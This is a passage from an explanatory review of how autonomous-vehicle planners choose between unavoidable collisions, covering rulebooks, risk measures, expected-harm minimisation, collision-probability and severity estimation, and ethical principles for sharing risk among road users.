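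If the planner predicts a collision, neither A nor B ranks above the other, because B does worse on the vehicle rule, A does worse on the pedestrian rule, and no higher rule can make up for either. The rulebook still eliminates some plans, such as braking in a straight line at only 6 m/s², which does worse than A on the pedestrian rule and no better on any other rule.

Ranking one collision rule above the other could settle the matter, but either order gives strange results. If the pedestrian rule ranks higher, the car accepts a head-on crash at a closing speed of 68 km/h to avoid hitting the pedestrian at 16 km/h. If the vehicle rule ranks higher, the car hits the pedestrian at 50 km/h to avoid scraping the oncoming car. RSS would lead to the same choice as this second ranking.

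*Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) mentions a real crash similar to option B. A Tesla in Romania swerved into the opposite lane to avoid a person who had fallen onto the road, and it hit an oncoming car.

Censi and colleagues tested a similar choice on nuTonomy's research car, a Renault Zoe. They had the planner respond to two simulated vehicles that suddenly appeared about 12 m ahead, one in each lane, both moving towards the car at 1 m/s. The car was doing 9.5 m/s (34 km/h) and could brake at no more than 3.5 m/s², so it could not avoid hitting one of them. When one rule covered all collisions and measured them by impact speed, the planner swerved and hit the vehicle in the opposite lane, because the longer path gave it more room to brake. The researchers then split the rule in two, giving priority to avoiding collisions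 that would be the car's fault over those that somebody else caused. With these rules, the planner stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle that was travelling the wrong way, at a higher speed than if it had swerved.

### Finding the best plan

A rulebook defines which of two trajectories is better, but a planner still has to find the best trajectory among a vast number of candidates. Wongpiromsarn, Konstantin Slutsky and Emilio Frazzoli address this search problem in *Formal Specification and Control Synthesis of Autonomous Robots Using Rulebooks* (IEEE Transactions on Robotics, February 2026). Control synthesis means computing a robot's plan automatically from formal requirements.

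Wongpiromsarn explains that their algorithms need rules whose violations add up along the route. Time spent outside the lane adds up this way, but the greatest distance outside the lane does not. The planner can then use dynamic programming, which builds the best long plans from the best short ones instead of examining every route separately.

According to Iowa State University, the method finds every plan that is optimal under the rulebook, while most planners return only one. After a crash, an investigator could check whether the car's choice was among them. Wongpiromsarn also reports that the algorithms outperformed standard planners in situations where standard planners fail. The university's account gives no figures, so it is hard to tell how large the advantage was or whether any test involved an unavoidable collision.

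### When the outcome is uncertain

The original rulebook compares outcomes, which nobody knows until everyone has moved. It suits an inquiry after a crash better than a planner that has to choose beforehand. Wongpiromsarn's *Risk-Aware Rulebooks*, from March 2026, adapts it to compare trajectories in advance. The planner has a list of scenarios with probabilities, and other people's behaviour in each scenario may depend on what the car does. Every rule then has a range of possible violations for each trajectory τ, and a *risk measure* ρ condenses that range into one number. The new rule is

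r_risk(τ) = max{ρ(r, τ) − γ, 0}

where γ is a threshold. Any risk up to γ counts as zero. Engineers can choose a different ρ and γ for each rule. Wongpiromsarn discusses four risk measures:

- the average violation;
- the worst possible violation;
- *value at risk*, the level that the violation stays within with a chosen probability, say 99 per cent;
- *conditional value at risk*, roughly the average of the violations beyond that level.

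The result is still a rulebook, so its preferences can't form a cycle. Wongpiromsarn also proves that the chosen trajectory is a defensible tradeoff. If another trajectory has a lower risk under some rule, it must do worse than the chosen one in at least some possible scenarios under a rule that does not rank lower.

In her worked example, a car is travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) and some pedestrians are walking on the pavement 25 m ahead. There is a 0.1 per cent chance that one steps out whatever the car does. There is a further 0.9 per cent chance that one steps out if the car slows at all, because they think it is giving way, and another 1 per cent chance if it brakes harder than 3 m/s². Avoiding pedestrians ranks above lane keeping, which ranks above both traffic flow and comfort. She scores a violation of the pedestrian rule as the square of the impact speed.

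| Trajectory | Chance of hitting someone | Violation if it does | Average violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold speed | 0.1% | 225 | 0.225 |
| Slow gently at 1 m/s² | 1% | 175 | 1.75 |
| Brake to a stop at 4.5 m/s² | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hold speed, move 1 m sideways | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Slowing gently has a better worst case than holding speed, but it is nearly eight times as bad on average because it encourages people to cross. Any of the four actions can rank best, depending on the measure and thresholds. If the rule allows a 0.1 per cent chance of a collision, the car holds its speed. If it allows less, the car either brakes to a stop or moves over, depending on the threshold for lane keeping. With the worst-case measure and a threshold between 175 and 225, the car slows gently. The order of the rules is the same in every case, so setting the measures and thresholds influences the car's choice as much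 as setting the order does.

The same is true of options A and B. Suppose the vehicle rule tolerates a collision probability of up to 5 per cent. If the planner estimates a 4 per cent chance of a collision with the oncoming car, B satisfies the rule and the planner chooses it. If the estimate is 6 per cent, B violates the rule and both options remain. A planner can hardly predict another driver's reaction accurately enough in a fraction of a second to tell 4 per cent from 6.

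Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks*, published in September, provides an algorithm that works even when violations don't add up. It only needs to be able to calculate the risk of any given plan, and to know a limit L on how fast that risk can change from one plan to a similar one. It starts by turning the rulebook into a single ranking, then works through the rules from the top:

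1. It divides the space of possible plans into boxes and calculates the risk of the plan at the centre of each box.
2. Every other plan in the box must have a risk within L × R of that value, where R is at least the distance from the centre to the farthest corner.
3. It discards any box in which even the most optimistic value is worse than the best plan found so far, splits the widest box that is left, and repeats.
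4. Once it has found a plan within the threshold, it stops trying to reduce that risk further and only works out which other plans are acceptable too.
5. When it has finished with a rule, or used up the time allowed for it, it takes the remaining plans on to the next rule.

The algorithm can stop at any time and return a plan. For each rule, it also returns a proven limit on how much better any plan still under consideration at that level could have been.

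Wongpiromsarn tested the algorithm on a simulated motorway merge in which some surrounding drivers react late, weakly or not at all. The rules, from most to least important, were to avoid collisions, not to force the car behind to brake hard, to keep a three-second gap, and to drive comfortably. The algorithm had 50 ms to plan and reached its final plan within 22 ms.

That is fast enough for a car, but the figure excludes the time needed for the roughly 370 risk calculations in each run. Wongpiromsarn notes that a neural network usually replaces the simulation in practice, and then the risks are only as reliable as the network. She also estimated L by sampling, so the proven limits in this test depend on that estimate being high enough. The starting plan already satisfied the collision rule, so the algorithm never had to choose between collisions.

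### Tiny differences at the top

Under a strict ranking, any improvement on the top rule outweighs any violation of the rules below it. Suppose the top rule protects pedestrians, and one trajectory hits the pedestrian at 16 km/h while another hits them at 15.9 km/h and then runs into the oncoming car. The planner picks the second. Few people would accept a second crash to reduce the impact speed by 0.1 km/h, and the planner can't predict impact speeds that precisely.

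Wongpiromsarn addresses this with a threshold. The planner treats any risk below it as zero, so it stops trying to reduce the risk under the top rule and considers lower rules. This works well in normal driving, where the risk of a collision is usually far below any sensible threshold. But when a collision is unavoidable, every option may be above the threshold, and then even a tiny difference under the top rule outweighs all the lower rules. With a threshold of 10 km/h, for example, the planner still prefers 15.9 km/h to 16, whatever the lower rules favor. Raising the threshold to 20 km/h would fix this case, but then the pedestrian rule would give the car no reason to brake from 20 km/h to 5.

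Engineers could instead measure impact speed in steps, such as 5 km/h. The definition allows this, since any non-negative function can serve as a rule. Differences within a step would no longer matter, but a tiny difference that crosses a boundary between steps still would.

Designers could also give the two collision rules equal rank and merge them into a weighted sum, so that a large harm to one person can outweigh a small harm to another. That brings back the weights that rulebooks were meant to replace, but only among collisions. Comfort and journey time would still carry no weight against a collision. This seems the most sensible compromise. Ranking works well when any violation of one rule is worse than any violation of the other, as with hitting someone and leaving the lane, but it works badly between two injuries because most of us care how serious each one is.

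### Who sets the order

Censi and colleagues think national or global regulations, rather than engineers, should set the priorities that concern safety and liability, after an informed public debate. Manufacturers would choose the rest. At the time, nuTonomy's production code had about 15 rules. The researchers estimated that covering all the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including rare ones such as not scaring farm animals, in roughly a dozen priority groups. They consider the order of these groups open to discussion, except that human safety comes first.

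Censi and colleagues prove that three changes to a rulebook never reverse its existing strict preferences: ranking two rules that were incomparable, merging two rules of equal rank, and adding a new rule below all the others. A regulator can therefore publish a short rulebook, and a manufacturer can extend it in these ways without contradicting it.

In Iowa State University's account, Slutsky gives the example of a law that puts "avoid harming humans or property" at the top and leaves manufacturers to decide whether staying in the lane matters more than staying away from the kerb. Such a law would settle the easy cases but not the choice between A and B, because both break the top rule. To settle that choice, the law would also have to specify how to weigh harm to a pedestrian against harm to the people in the other car. Later sections cover the legal limits on ranking people. If regulators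 later found that they had left out an important rule, adding it near the top could reverse choices that the old rulebook had settled.

Even when the law leaves some rules incomparable, a car's software ends up ranking them. The September algorithm needs a single ranking, and nuTonomy's developers likewise resolved ambiguities until they had one. Wongpiromsarn points out that such a ranking can always be made without contradicting the original rulebook, and that the best plan under it is also optimal under the original. So if regulators leave the two collision rules incomparable, one manufacturer could build cars that choose A and another cars that choose B, and both would comply.

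Wongpiromsarn hopes that courts will use rulebooks to judge whether a robot followed the priorities that society had set. In this case, a court would find that either car had followed them. The court could at least see that somebody had made a choice, which is harder to see with a weighted sum.

A written ranking of rules also gives safety engineers a standard to test against. *Safety of the Intended Driving Behavior Using Rulebooks* (2021) connects rulebooks to SOTIF, a process for showing that a vehicle behaves safely when nothing in it has malfunctioned. The process begins with a full description of what the vehicle should do, but nobody can list the correct manoeuvre for every situation. A rulebook can serve as that description because it compares any two trajectories by the same rules, even in situations that nobody foresaw, as long as the rules cover what matters in them.

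### Do people rank rules this way?

Wongpiromsarn argues that rulebooks resemble human reasoning. In her view, people follow the most important rules first and turn to lesser goals only once they have met those rules or found that they can't.

The evidence for this is mixed. *The Reasonable Crowd* (2021), by Helou, Dusi and colleagues, proposed the rulebook that Wongpiromsarn uses in her pavement example. She reports that the paper used preference data to show that people disagree about the best way to drive. If so, no single order can match everyone's judgement, although each person might still have their own. She considers the disagreement consistent with her own result that no trajectory is best under every choice of risk measure and threshold.

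A ranking that puts pedestrians first and tolerates no risk to them would forbid some everyday driving. Wongpiromsarn says most human drivers hold their speed in the middle of the lane when they pass people on a pavement. The ranking would forbid this because moving over or stopping is slightly safer. Human drivers evidently accept a small risk to pedestrians to get where they are going, so a rulebook that puts pedestrians first can match their behaviour only if its top rule tolerates some risk. Engineers can set a risk threshold above zero, or use a risk measure such as value at risk, which ignores sufficiently unlikely collisions.

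## Planners that minimise expected harm

A rulebook that leaves pedestrian and vehicle collisions unranked cannot choose between braking into the pedestrian 15 m ahead and swerving at the risk of a head-on crash. A planner that minimises *expected harm* can, because it measures every possible collision on one scale. Expected harm is another name for risk, and the planner calculates it in this order:

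1. It generates a set of candidate trajectories.
2. It predicts where the other road users will go, and how far out those predictions could be.
3. For each candidate, it estimates the probability of hitting each road user.
4. It estimates how severe each of those collisions would be from the impact speed, the angle, the masses and the type of road user.
5. It multiplies each probability by its severity and adds up the results.
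6. It picks the candidate with the lowest total, starts to carry it out, and returns to step 1 with new sensor data.

### Options A and B in numbers

All the probabilities in this example are invented. In option A, the car brakes in a straight line and is certain to hit the pedestrian at about 16 km/h, which gives the pedestrian a 5 per cent chance of serious injury. In option B, the car swerves and has a 10 per cent chance of a head-on crash. There is one person in each car, and a crash would give each of them a 30 per cent chance of serious injury. The expected numbers of serious injuries are

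A: 1 × 0.05 = 0.05

B: 0.10 × (0.30 + 0.30) = 0.06

so the car brakes. If the chance of a crash is 8 per cent instead of 10, B comes to 0.048 and the car swerves. The two options break even at 8.3 per cent. Modest changes to the other inputs also reverse the choice:

| Assumption changed | A | B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.050 | 0.060 | Brake |
| Chance of a head-on crash is 8% | 0.050 | 0.048 | Swerve |
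| Chance of serious injury to the pedestrian is 7% | 0.070 | 0.060 | Swerve |
| Chance of serious injury in the cars is 20% each | 0.050 | 0.040 | Swerve |
| The self-driving car is empty | 0.050 | 0.030 | Swerve |

Small errors in predicting the oncoming driver's behaviour will therefore often reverse the choice, but near the break-even point the wrong choice adds little expected harm. If the true chance of a crash is 8 per cent and the car brakes anyway, expected harm is only 0.002 higher than necessary.

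Large errors matter much more, and underestimating the risk of swerving can do far more harm than overestimating it. If the planner estimates 8 per cent and the truth is 40 per cent, swerving has an expected harm of 0.24, nearly five times that of braking. Braking when swerving would have been safer can add at most 0.05, the entire expected harm of braking. With these numbers, it would be sensible to brake unless the estimate favoured the swerve by a clear margin.

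The sum also gives a serious injury the same weight no matter who suffers it. This is one of several possible principles, and a later section covers the others.

### Candidates and predictions

A planner can only choose the least harmful path from the candidates it considers. *Motion Planning of Vehicles for Crash Mitigation in Emergency Driving Scenarios* uses candidates based on clothoids, curves like the path of a car whose driver turns the wheel at a steady rate. A simple model of the car then gives its position and angle along each path, which the planner needs to work out how the vehicles would collide. If the candidates included only full braking and full steering, the planner would miss the combinations of the two that the friction circle allows.

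Predicting other people is harder. The simplest method centres a bell curve on each person's most likely position and widens it with time. This works badly when somebody might do one of two very different things. For example, the oncoming driver may brake hard or may not notice our car at all. A bell curve centred between those possibilities gives the highest probability to gentle braking, which could be the least likely of the three responses.

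Börve, Murgovski and Laine (2025), in *Tight Collision Avoidance for Stochastic Optimal Control*, plan for each of the other driver's possible decisions separately. They assume that the driver picks from a short list, with probabilities that depend on what every vehicle is doing, including the self-driving one. The planner builds a tree of possible futures. Two choices at each of six time steps would give 64 futures, and every further step would double the number, so Börve and colleagues let the tree branch only at a few chosen points. In their illustration, three branching points give four futures. They tested the method in simulations of slow, dense traffic with one human driver, where leaving out a possible future is less dangerous than it would be in an emergency.

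### Model predictive control

Many planners use *model predictive control* to search for a plan and repeatedly update it. The planner uses a mathematical model of how the car responds to steering and braking to search for the sequence of commands with the lowest total cost over its horizon. It sends only the first command to the car, measures what happened, and searches again. A planner with a two-second horizon that updates every fifth of a second carries out a tenth of each plan before replacing it. It usually starts from one plan and keeps adjusting it, rather than comparing a fixed list of candidates.

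Frequent replanning can do harm when two options have nearly equal expected harm. If the estimated chance of a head-on crash goes from 10 per cent to 8 and back to 10, the car may brake, start to swerve and then brake again, which could be worse than sticking with either one.

*RCMS* (Tariq, Isele and colleagues, 2023) deals with a similar problem. It describes a system that works alongside any existing planner and takes over when the risk is high, either to avoid the collision or, if a crash is inevitable, to make it less severe. The system uses a *hysteresis band*, so once it switches on, it stays on until the risk falls well below the level that triggered it. Engineers could apply the same method to A and B, so that the car switches from one to the other only when the other is clearly better.

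### Estimating the probability of a collision

Planners usually estimate a collision probability by *Monte Carlo sampling*. The computer draws thousands of possible positions and headings for the other vehicle and counts how many overlap with the car. The result varies from one set of draws to the next. If the true chance of a head-on crash were 8 per cent, an estimate from 1,000 draws would exceed the break-even point of 8.3 per cent about a third of the time, and the car would brake when it should have swerved. With 10,000 draws, this would still happen about one time in nine.

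In *Collision Probability Estimation for Optimization-based Vehicular Motion Planning*, Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2025) simulated a car that overtakes a slower vehicle while keeping the probability of a collision below a limit. They ran the same scenario eight times with 1,000 draws per estimate. Noise in the estimates made the car take a different path each time, and in four of the runs the planner at some point could find no plan within the limit.

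The alternative from Tolksdorf and colleagues covers each vehicle with overlapping circles. For each position the other vehicle might occupy, it calculates the exact range of headings at which two circles touch, then adds up the probability of those headings over all positions. The calculation always gives the same answer for the same inputs and, with three circles per vehicle, is about 23 times as fast as sampling with 10,000 draws. Because the circles extend beyond the bodywork, the estimated collision probability is provably never too low, provided that the assumed uncertainty is right.

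Overestimating the probability of a collision is safe when the car only has to keep its distance, but less safe when it has to choose between two collisions. When two vehicles passed each other in opposite lanes, representing each vehicle with two circles instead of three raised the estimate by up to about ten percentage points. In the pedestrian example, an error of that size would make the car hit the pedestrian to avoid a head-on crash that was very unlikely to happen.

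### Estimating severity

In a follow-up, Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Estimation for Automated Driving*, add severity to the calculation. They average the severity over the other vehicle's uncertain position, heading and speed. Since the circles correspond to the front, middle and rear of each vehicle, the planner can give every pairing its own severity. When several pairs of circles overlap at once, it takes the average. The severity of each pairing is

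s = w × m₁m₂ / (2(m₁ + m₂)) × V

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and w is a weight that the engineer sets by hand. In their example, collisions between the front of one vehicle and the side of another get the largest weights. V depends on the speeds. It is v₁² + v₂² in a head-on collision, v₁² − v₂² when vehicle 1 runs into the back of vehicle 2, and the square of the striking vehicle's speed in a side collision.

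These speed terms are questionable. If two vehicles lock together, the energy their bodywork absorbs depends on the square of their closing speed. The formula gives half that energy when two cars meet head-on at the same speed, and three times that energy when a car at 20 m/s runs into one at 10 m/s. The weights could correct this for one pair of speeds but not for every pair. In the tests, the risk at first contact was only about a third higher for the head-on collision than for the rear-end one.

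A planner should count each collision once, at the moment of contact. Tolksdorf and colleagues let the simulated vehicles pass through each other, and the risk kept rising after first contact. Adding up the risk at every time step would therefore count a single collision several times.

The bigger problem with using energy to measure severity is that a collision with a pedestrian involves little of it, because a person is so much lighter than a car. If pedestrians and cars are weighted equally, the formula gives the same severity to a 1,500 kg car that hits a 75 kg pedestrian at 50 km/h as to one that hits a stationary car of its own size at 15 km/h. The first collision could easily kill the pedestrian, while the second would probably dent a bumper. A realistic severity for pedestrian collisions therefore depends on the weight that the engineer gives to pedestrians.

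*Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) has a more suitable measure. It estimates harm separately for each party from an effective collision speed, which depends on both masses, both speeds and the angle between them. If the two lock together, the change in one party's speed is

Δv₁ = m₂ / (m₁ + m₂) × closing speed

In option A, the pedestrian's speed changes by about 15 km/h and the car's by less than 1 km/h. These changes are a much better indication of who gets hurt.

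Neither measure includes age, height or how the pedestrian's head hits the road, and these probably matter most in slow collisions. The 5 per cent in option A is therefore one of the least certain numbers in the example, although the choice depends directly on it. A model fitted to recorded crashes may also overestimate the danger at low speeds, because people who are knocked over gently and walk away don't always report it. If the true figure is between 2 and 10 per cent, the break-even chance of a head-on crash is between 3 and 17 per cent.

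### The Waterloo planner

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2019) at the University of Waterloo in Canada described an early planner of this kind in *Crash Mitigation in Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles*. It uses model predictive control with an *artificial potential field*, a penalty that rises as the car gets closer to an obstacle. The cost function also covers stability, road rules and how well the car follows its commands. When the planner cannot avoid a collision, it adds the potential severity of the crash to the cost function. In simulations, the planner avoided obstacles when possible and otherwise reduced the severity of the crash.

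The planner described in the University of Waterloo's *System can minimize damage when self-driving vehicles crash* has a first rule of avoiding pedestrians. It then compares relative speeds, angles, masses and types of vehicle. The university says the researchers left out complex ethical questions, such as whether a car should put its own occupants first, but putting pedestrians first already answers one such question.

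The trade magazine Inside Unmanned Systems gives the example of choosing to hit a passenger vehicle rather than a large truck. By the formula for the change in speed, a 1.5-tonne car in a head-on crash at a closing speed of 60 km/h changes speed by 30 km/h if it hits another car of the same mass, but by 55 km/h if it hits a 15-tonne truck. The people in the other car would also undergo a change of 30 km/h, while the truck driver would undergo a change of only 5 km/h. Hitting the car may well cause less total harm, because injuries tend to get worse faster than speed rises, but it shifts part of the harm to the people in the other car.

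*Prioritized Obstacle Avoidance in Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, a Waterloo thesis by Rasekhipour, one of Wang's co-authors, goes further towards ranking. Its planner separates obstacles the car can drive over from those it can't, then ranks the second group by how serious a collision would be and considers them in that order, like a lexicographic rulebook. Rasekhipour sped up the search by replacing the curved limits on tyre forces and free space with straight-line approximations, and showed on a test vehicle that the planner could run in real time.

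### After the first impact

Many harm calculations stop at the moment of impact. *Predicting Autonomous Vehicle Collision Injury Severity Levels for Ethical Decision Making* (2022), for instance, ends its simulation as soon as the car hits a barrier or a group of pedestrians. A real car usually keeps moving after the impact and can injure more people.

In option A, the car still travels 1.2 m before it stops, even if it keeps braking fully. If it released the brakes on contact, it could run over the person it had just knocked down.

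Option B also poses a less obvious danger to the pedestrian it is meant to save. Suppose our car passes the pedestrian at 18 km/h and then hits the oncoming car head-on while that car is still doing 50 km/h. If the two cars have the same mass and lock together, the wreck moves back towards the pedestrian at (50 − 18) / 2 = 16 km/h. A glancing blow would spin the cars instead, perhaps onto the pavement. A planner that models only the first impact would record the pedestrian as safe in both cases.

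*A Framework for Collision-Tolerant Optimal Trajectory Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (Mote, Afman and Feron, 2016) proposed planning a vehicle's trajectory both up to and after a collision. This requires a model of how the vehicles rebound and a function that measures the damage. The paper reasoned that a robot able to withstand collisions could plan better paths by allowing some, but the same method can also identify which impact would leave a car under control. Parseh, Nybacka and Asplund later applied the idea to road vehicles, with a planner that accounts for motion after an impact when minimising risk.

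Such predictions are rough, because a small change in the angle of contact can reverse the direction of a spin. Engineers could still get much of the benefit from a simple rule to keep braking after a crash. The rule has to be specified because a learned planner may not brake on its own. The planner in *PlanT 2.0* (2025) was trained only on successful drives, and after a simulated collision it often kept accelerating and hit something else.

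### Evasive manoeuvres in simulation

The T-junction study by Arab and colleagues (April 2026) tests how much steering helps beyond braking alone. Their planner grows a tree of random trajectories from the car's current state. If a branch gets past the truck blocking the road, the car follows it. Otherwise, the car takes a branch that stops it or leaves it with as little momentum as possible.

The main comparison covers 1,165 combinations of speed (30 to 72 km/h) and time to collision (a quarter of a second to nearly three seconds). Emergency braking alone avoided the truck in 45 per cent of these cases, compared with 81 per cent for evasive steering.

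The mean impact speeds of 9.0 km/h with steering and 18.9 km/h with braking alone are hard to interpret, because Arab and colleagues do not say whether an avoided collision counts as an impact at 0 km/h. If it does, the collisions that still happened averaged about 47 km/h with steering and 34 km/h with braking alone, which would mean that steering prevented many of the milder crashes and left the worst ones.

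The planner failed to avoid the truck but still made the crash milder in only 22 of the combinations (1.9 per cent). Arab and colleagues attribute this to the shape of the junction, where stopping and steering past the truck are about equally hard, so a car that can't do one usually can't do the other and hits the truck at high speed. But the figure looks too low, because they also report that the manoeuvres reduced the loss in 91 per cent of combinations, ten points more than the share in which the car avoided the truck. The 1.9 per cent must therefore depend on a narrow definition of a milder crash. It does not mean that braking before an unavoidable impact is rarely worthwhile, since half a second of braking at 8 m/s² takes 14 km/h off the speed.

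The main comparison also assumes favourable conditions. The road is dry, with grip of nearly 10 m/s², and the formula for how much warning a car needs to stop, v / (2μg), where μ is the friction coefficient and g is gravity, does not include any delay. By that formula, a car at 50 km/h can stop with 0.7 s of warning. The car in the pedestrian example has 1.1 s and still hits the pedestrian, because its software takes 0.3 s to react and its tyres have less grip. The runs most relevant to that example are the few that varied the width of the gap beside the truck. When the gap was narrow, steering never got the car past.

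Arab and colleagues claim that their tests cover 100 per cent of hazards, unsafe control actions and the parameter space, and that traditional methods cover 1 per cent or less of the parameter space. They acknowledge that the first two figures are 100 per cent "by construction". They wrote the tests from a list of hazards, so every hazard on the list has a test, but this doesn't show that the list is complete. The third figure is the share of cells tested in a grid that they defined themselves, for one junction and one truck speed. A fine grid is still useful, because a coarse grid of 25 runs misplaced the boundary between avoidable and unavoidable collisions by up to half a second, or 7 m at 50 km/h.

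Their severity scale has a similar weakness. It has seven levels, from a dissatisfied customer to a death, and they average the number of levels by which each manoeuvre reduces the loss. This counts a reduction from death to injury the same as one from minor property damage to a dissatisfied customer. The manuscript is still under review at a journal.

### Swerving with a real car

Physical tests published by Gharavi and colleagues in February 2026 show some difficulties that such simulations leave out. Their electric car drove at 18 to 25 km/h towards a stationary obstacle that appeared 1.4 to 5 s ahead. In the hardest run, described in the first section, only the crude backup planner found a path around the obstacle.

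The easier runs also had problems. Gharavi and colleagues limited each search to ten iterations to keep the onboard computer from stalling. With so few iterations, model predictive control overreacted and steered close to the limit even with three seconds of warning. Blending in the crude planner's command made the swerve smoother. The car also received its satellite position only once a second, which delayed its return to the original line. The delay didn't matter on an empty field, but a car that stays too long in the opposite lane might hit somebody.

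In the fastest runs, steering alone could not move the car far enough sideways in time, so the planner also sped up. This worked, but a failed swerve would have ended in a harder impact, and the cost function had no term for severity. A planner that minimises harm might well have rejected the manoeuvre because of that risk. Speeding up would not help at 50 km/h, where grip limits how quickly a car can move sideways and a higher speed only leaves it less time.

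### Computing time and proof

The amount of calculation grows quickly. A planner that compares 200 trajectories against five road users at 30 points in time needs 30,000 estimates of collision probability. If it updates every fifth of a second, it has less than seven millionths of a second for each estimate. Tolksdorf and colleagues therefore work out the geometry of the circles once, before the drive, so that only the probabilities have to be calculated on the road. *Collision Avoidance for Dynamic Obstacles with Uncertain Predictions using Model Predictive Control* (2022) evaluates a planner by how quickly it finds a solution and how often it fails to find one, since a backup planner then has to take over.

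Engineers can prove less about these planners than about RSS. The strongest results concern *chance constraints*, which require the probability of a collision to stay below a limit. If the estimated probability is never too low and the predictions are right, a limit of 1 per cent keeps the true probability below 1 per cent. The limit may apply to each time step or to the whole horizon. With a limit of 1 per cent at each of 30 steps, the chance of a collision over the whole horizon could reach 26 per cent if the steps were independent.

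These proofs fail when harm cannot be avoided. Tolksdorf and colleagues note that model predictive control with such constraints does not generally guarantee that a planner with a feasible plan now will still have one at the next step. Once a collision is unavoidable, there may be no plan that satisfies the limit, and the planner can then only minimise the risk.

The planner may not find the plan with the least expected harm. A search that starts from one plan and keeps improving it can stop at a *local minimum*, a plan that is better than any similar plan but worse than a quite different one. For example, a planner that starts from a swerve might find the best possible swerve and never consider braking. Engineers can reduce this risk by running one search from full braking and another from a swerve and comparing the results, but that takes twice the computing when the car has the least time.

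## Whose risk counts: ethical principles and legal limits

A planner that minimises total harm can still move risk from one person to another. Giving a cyclist more room, for example, makes the cyclist safer but oncoming drivers slightly less safe. People may care about who bears the risk as well as the total. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) quotes the researcher Noah Goodall's example of self-driving cars that kill 1,000 fewer car occupants but 100 more pedestrians. The public might reject such cars even though they would save 900 lives overall.

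Manufacturers have a commercial reason to shift risk away from passengers. In *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022) point out that passengers have an incentive to ride in cars that protect them whatever the harm to others. Their planner, developed at the Technical University of Munich, is designed to share risk fairly among everyone on the road.

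### The Munich planner

The planner samples many trajectories and calculates each road user's risk separately for each one. It measures harm on a scale from 0 to 1, using the probability of a serious injury. Geisslinger and colleagues fitted this scale to US crash records, with one curve for people inside vehicles and another for pedestrians and cyclists. They deliberately left out age, gender and property damage. A person's risk is the highest value of collision probability times harm at any moment along the trajectory, so the planner does not count one collision several times.

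It then applies a *maximum acceptable risk*. The planner may choose a trajectory above this limit only if it has nothing better. In one illustration, the car stays behind a cyclist because overtaking would exceed the limit. If some trajectories are acceptable, the planner weighs risk against comfort and progress. If none is, it ignores comfort and progress and minimises this risk cost:

J_risk = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M − w_B J_R

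The weights w set the importance of each term:

- J_B is the average risk per road user, so minimising it minimises total risk.
- J_E is the average difference in risk between any two road users, which is zero when everyone's risk is equal.
- J_M is the worst harm that anyone could suffer, however unlikely, raised to a power γ of at least 1. Geisslinger and colleagues base it on the philosopher John Rawls's idea of giving priority to the worst-off.
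- J_R is a discount for responsibility. It reduces the weight that J_B gives to the risk of people who helped to cause the danger.

The planner discounts each road user's risk in J_B according to their share of responsibility. It works out the area that each road user could legally reach, and holds them responsible if they break a traffic rule by leaving it. It also gives every motor vehicle a small share because of its mass, and gives more to a driver who had room to avoid the collision, such as one who runs into the car in front. Nobody's share can reach 100 per cent, because the planner would then ignore that person's risk altogether.

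This works only if J_R is divided by the number of road users, as J_B is. The preprint's formula omits the division, probably by mistake. In a scene with three road users, the formula as written would favor *increasing* the responsible person's risk if the share were above one third.

### Options A and B under each principle

Suppose again that the car can brake and hit the pedestrian (A) or swerve, with an 8 per cent chance of a head-on crash (B). In the invented figures used earlier, the pedestrian has a 5 per cent chance of serious injury in A. Each car has one occupant, who would have a 30 per cent chance of serious injury if the cars crashed in B. In A, the pedestrian's risk is therefore 1 × 0.05 = 0.05, and the occupants have none. In B, the pedestrian has no risk, and each occupant's risk is 0.08 × 0.30 = 0.024.

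| Principle | A | B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least total risk | 0.05 + 0 + 0 = 0.05 | 0 + 0.024 + 0.024 = 0.048 | Swerve |
| Most equal risk (average difference) | (0.05 + 0.05 + 0) / 3 = 0.033 | (0.024 + 0.024 + 0) / 3 = 0.016 | Swerve |
| Least worst harm | 0.05 | 0.30 | Brake |

To combine them, the planner divides total risk by three, which gives 0.017 for A and 0.016 for B. With equal weights, γ at 1 and no discount for responsibility, the cost of A is 0.017 + 0.033 + 0.05 = 0.10, and the cost of B is 0.016 + 0.016 + 0.30 = 0.33. The car brakes because the cost of A is less than a third of the cost of B.

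The worst-harm term dominates because it is the only one that does not depend on probability. With these weights, the car would still brake and hit the pedestrian for certain even if the chance of a head-on crash were one in a million.

Geisslinger and colleagues introduced γ to compensate for this. The car in the example still brakes when γ is 3 but swerves when γ is 4, and it is hard to think of a moral reason to prefer either value.

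Small shares of responsibility can also change the car's choice. If the planner held only the pedestrian responsible, at 5 per cent, the pedestrian's risk would count as 0.0475, and the car would brake even if it considered only total risk. But the planner also assigns each of the cars a small share, which would shift the choice back towards swerving.

Geisslinger and colleagues hope the discount will discourage people who know the car will stop from stepping out on purpose. They also admit that software can't judge responsibility well. A pedestrian may run into the road out of carelessness or because somebody is chasing them. Most people would blame a nine-year-old who runs out from behind a parked car less than an adult who did the same, but a planner that ignores age treats them alike.

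### When the principles conflict

Kirchmair and Paulo (2023) criticised this approach in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*. According to *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026), Kirchmair and Paulo object that the planner uses some principles out of context and that the principles can directly conflict in certain scenarios.

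The principles conflict in the pedestrian example, where two favour swerving and the third favours braking. Rawls's idea is also used outside its original context. He was writing about the basic institutions of a society, where the worst-off are the people with the poorest prospects in life, whereas the planner gives priority to the worst injury that could happen in the next few seconds. A person facing a remote chance of a terrible injury is not obviously worse off than one who is certain to be hit.

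Conflict between principles doesn't by itself refute the planner. Geisslinger and colleagues argue in the original paper that no single principle is enough for ethical choices, and that a weighted sum is one way to settle conflicts between several. They leave the weights to future research and a social consensus, and suggest that different countries, or even individual users, might want different ones.

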